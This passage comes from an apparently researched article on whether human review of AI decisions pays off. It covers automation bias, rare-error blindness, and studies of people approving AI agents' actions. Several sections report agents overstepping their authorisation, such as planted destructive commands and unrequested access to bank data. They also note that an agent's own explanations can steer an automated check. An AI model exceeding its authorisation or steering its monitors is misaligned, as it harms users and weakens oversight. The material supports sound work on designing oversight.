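errors stopped = errors escalated × share that reviewers notice.

With the best use of the retailer's 100 daily reviews, reviewers see 32 of the 50 errors. If they notice 60% of those, they stop 19 and approve the other 13, but if they notice 13.6%, they stop only 4. Researchers measured rates close to these in two experiments, described below, in which people approved an AI agent's actions. The reviews cost $400 a day and prevent $768 of losses at the 60% rate, but only $174 at 13.6%. The retailer breaks even when reviewers notice about 31% of the errors they see.

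### The corrected threshold

The original cost threshold assumed that a reviewer catches every error. Let s be the share of errors that reviewers notice and correct. Acting alone still has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating now costs c_l for the review plus (1 − p) × (1 − s) × c_w for the errors that slip past the reviewer. Escalation is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × s × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l / (c_w × s).

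With a $4 review, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cost of an error | Reviewers notice every error | They notice 60% | They notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| $400 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| $4,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

For a $400 error, the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.93 if reviewers notice 13.6% of errors. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right about such a request. A $4 review prevents an average loss of $12 if the reviewer notices 60% of errors. If the reviewer notices 13.6%, it prevents an average loss of $2.72, which is less than the review costs.

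For a $40 error, the threshold of 0.26 means that a review is worth its cost only when the model is wrong about three times in four. If the model were wrong that often on some type of request, the retailer could reverse its answers. If reviewers notice less than 10% of errors, a $4 review of a $40 decision is never worth its cost.

The formula leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If reviewers overturn a share f of the correct decisions they see, and each of these mistakes costs as much as any other error, the threshold becomes (s − c_l/c_w) / (s + f). With s at 60% and f at 5%, the threshold for a $40 error drops from 0.83 to 0.77.

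### How many dangerous commands people stopped

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how closely people read these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check for irreversible or destructive actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

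Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached the fiftieth request may have been clicking through requests quickly from the start.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

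The design probably lowered the testers' score. They weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Anthropic made the automated check and published the result while announcing that the check would become the default. The published result doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

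Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, helps fill that last gap. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the article calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the check in the larger test still let 11% of the commands through.

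Data from real work are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may well get more attention because they arrive before the work starts and take some reading. But people also reject plans because they want something different, and most single requests are for safe commands that deserve approval. The two rates therefore don't measure how many errors people notice, though they do suggest that an operator should ask one substantial question instead of many small ones where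 it can.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of them. They saw a plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and had only 18 decisions to make.

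Approval varied a lot by action. Of those 34 people, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, so some of the approved actions may have been help that people were glad to have.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in a mammography experiment that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical studies. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8%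 when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures probably overstate the problem in a clinic, because the readings had no consequences for patients and a real product wouldn't be wrong in 12 cases out of 40. But that error rate is roughly realistic for an escalation queue. The retailer's model is wrong on 5% of all requests and on 32% of the ones it escalates.

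An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In another study in the same review, ten British radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI markings. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Similarly, a refund reviewer who sees green ticks beside the checks a request has passed may not look for a problem that no check covers.

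Training doesn't reliably stop reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, it reduced their accuracy about equally, so the problem isn't specific to AI advice.

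People can also judge a case correctly and then follow the machine's wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which doctors in training changed the treatment plan to follow a wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. The retailer should therefore compare reviewers' final decisions with the right answer, because a refund can still go out after a reviewer has noted that it looks suspicious.

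Some reviewers do resist the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the false marking. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were less steady, so experience alone isn't much of a safeguard.

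### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

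Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The second session was also obviously a study, but we would expect people to try harder with patients who seemed real.

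Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people demand before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

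This suggests that giving reviewers too much feedback is risky. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. If errors are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no error to find, and people learn not to expect one. A refund reviewer who is told 95 times in a row that they were correct to agree with the model will probably need strong evidence to overturn its next decision.

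### Does a precise trigger keep reviewers alert?

A precise trigger raises the share of real errors in the queue, from 5% to 32% in the retailer's case. If the low-prevalence effect applies to refund requests as it does to images, the higher share should keep reviewers more alert.

An experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* gives a second reason to expect this. A mock model drew boxes around letters to mark them as targets. As the model became more accurate, people became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. When they realised it was performing badly, they searched more thoroughly. Reviewers of a well-chosen queue see the cases where the model performs worst, which should make them more suspicious of it.

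The closest test in medicine is by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They had radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and compared the results with the original screening decisions. The radiologists caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98%. Different radiologists did the two readings, and the second group had no earlier images to compare, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

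The extra alertness could do the retailer more harm than good. The table applies the radiologists' rates to the retailer's 100 escalated requests (32 errors and 68 correct). The last row uses the rates from a repeat session in which the radiologists also saw an AI's advice.

| Rates borrowed from | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 20 | 1 | 19 |
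| Half cancers, no AI advice | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Half cancers, with AI advice | 24 | 10 | 14 |

A hospital may accept many unnecessary follow-up tests to find one more cancer. For the retailer, refusing an honest customer costs about as much as paying a dishonest one, so the most alert reviewers in the table are the least useful. The retailer will need to count both kinds of mistake.

Yan's experiment includes a test with agents. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These bad actions made up 70% of the queue, compared with 39% for people who reviewed all 18 actions. Participants with the shorter queue stopped 54% of the bad actions, while those who reviewed everything stopped 60%, a gap that could easily be chance. In this short simulation, the more precise queue saved each participant eight decisions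 but did not make them stop more bad actions.

Neither study varied a trigger's precision while holding everything else fixed, so the retailer shouldn't count on a more precise trigger making reviewers more attentive. A precise trigger is still worth having because it sends reviewers more errors for the same money.

### What to show the reviewer

The retailer can show reviewers the model's answer before they decide, after they decide, or never. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the first two options in a study of 70 physicians working through difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who had only conventional resources scored 75%.

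The order hardly mattered in that trial, but the AI scored nearly 90% by itself, so following it was usually wise. In the retailer's queue, the model's answer is wrong about one time in three, so reviewers who see it first will start from a wrong answer far more often than the physicians did.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show both effects of advice on a queue full of real cases. Adding the AI's reading cut sensitivity from 81% to 75%, because the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. It also raised the share of healthy women they cleared from 67% to 86%, and cut the average double reading from 21 seconds to 13. However, the radiologists weren't reading that AI's own doubtful cases, whereas the retailer's reviewers are reading their model's. Advice from a second model that makes different errors would be closer to what the study tested.

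For refunds, it's reasonable to have reviewers record a decision before they see the model's. The model can still influence them afterward. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 physicians who gave their opinion first didn't discuss the case any further with the AI, but all 14 still changed something after reading its analysis. But the retailer would have each reviewer's first and final decisions on file. When a reviewer switched to the model's answer, the retailer could have a colleague review the case, and learn how often the first decision was right.

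The person who must approve an agent's action has to be shown that action, so the description in the request matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A description such as "Delete 412 photos from the shared folder" would let the user judge the effect.

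The agent's own explanation may make reviewers worse at noticing errors. Anthropic withholds it from the automated check so that the agent can't steer the check toward a bad decision, and found that including the agent's messages and tool outputs made the check worse at spotting overreach. That result is about a model, but persuasive text can mislead people too, which is another reason to show reviewers the records before the agent's reasoning.

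### A named reason or a confidence label

Reviewers might see only that the system escalated a request, or they might also see why. If they know that the system gets about a third of escalated requests wrong, they should be more willing to overturn its decisions, since people's expectations of how often errors occur seem to cause the low-prevalence effect. They may also overturn more correct decisions, as the radiologists did.

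Wording affects people's judgments in related tasks. *The message matters* reports that changing a computer's recommendation affects how many cancers people detect when cancers are rare. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts on a simulated medical task were less influenced by an AI's bias after a warning that it could be wrong. Neither paper compared reasons for escalating a case.

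There is a good argument for naming an input reason, such as "the customer reports no delivery, but the courier recorded a signature", because it tells the reviewer which two records to open. With only a label such as "confidence 0.62", the reviewer has to work through the whole request again. Sánchez suggests that a similar difference explains why AI helped doctors more in one trial than in another. In a trial of colonoscopy, an AI that marked suspicious spots raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores (76% with it, 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, because neither trial tested it.

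The drop from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI hadn't marked, reported in the same review, is a reason for caution. A reviewer who sees the label "courier conflict" may settle that question, feel finished and miss the forged receipt. A vague label at least doesn't draw attention away from other errors.

The retailer can find out which works better by randomly showing the named reason on half of the escalated requests and a plain "please check" on the other half. About 150 known errors in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share noticed from 60% to 75%. At 32 escalated errors a day, that takes about two working weeks, plus the work of establishing the right answers. If reviewers notice more errors when they see the named reason, input triggers have an advantage that comparing catch rates would not reveal.

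### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to do it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work the agent does for them, so they slowly lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

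The argument ends with a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train the next system. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next users even less careful.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The Claude Code experiment supports the claim that people approve without reading. In Sánchez's review, the most direct evidence for lasting loss of skill is a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that marks growths, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without the AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody has shown that the loss lasts.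 The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that a tired person won't read a better log, and that no interface can replace breaks or matching reviewers to work they understand. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on the approvals of inattentive users is a poor way to produce them.

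A different reply is that the way people oversee an agent changes as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. That fits a skilled supervisor who watches the work and steps in when something looks wrong. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, found that those who watch and interrupt also read approval requests less closely, and that only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents did. A count of interruptions doesn't show how many errors they stopped, so testing either this reply or the claim it answers requires measuring how many errors people catch.

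The retailer's reviewers are in a better position than someone who clicks through an agent's requests, because they decide whole cases, about 25 hard ones a day each. They stop seeing ordinary refunds, though, and so lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI help. The retailer could do this by having reviewers spend an hour a week deciding random requests from scratch, which would also supply new labelled cases for testing the triggers.

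### Plant known errors in the queue

It is hard to tell from reviewers' ordinary work what share of errors they notice, because nobody knows about the ones they missed. An operator can measure this share by planting cases with known answers. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, giving each planted case a fictitious name and history and blocking it from producing an official report. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Evans and colleagues suggested using the method as a routine audit.

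Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Their scanners can add an image of a gun or a bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, then display a message straight after a correct detection saying that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

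Planting may also improve performance directly. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the trials. They also tried adding 50 trials with feedback, either all or half of which contained a T. Both versions helped the students find more real targets, with hardly any false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the planted trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only with targets that resembled the planted ones. So a retailer that plants only forged receipts shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting hijacked accounts.

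The gain may not hold outside the laboratory, and it may be no larger than the gain from other methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planting test cases is mainly a way to measure reviewers' attention, and any improvement in detection is secondary.

The 50 errors in the retailer's labelled sample are a good source of planted cases, because they include errors that nobody had noticed at the time. The retailer would change the names and dates, block any payment, and show each case with a model answer and a reason, as it would a real one. A reviewer who has already decided one of these requests would need a different one. Planting five cases a day would cost $20 a day in reviewing time and yield 100 results in 20 working days. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100, the true share they catch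 is probably between 50% and 70%. The retailer should also check whether reviewers overturn correct decisions, by having a second reviewer look at a random sample of the decisions that colleagues overturned.

Staff should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors will learn to recognise them. It is safer to use the results to decide when reviewers need a break or a change of task, for instance by comparing the first hour of a shift with the last.

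The retailer then uses the measured share as s in the corrected threshold. If reviewers catch fewer than about 31 of the 100 planted errors, the retailer's reviews probably cost more than they save. Before sending reviewers more cases, it should change what they see or how long they work.
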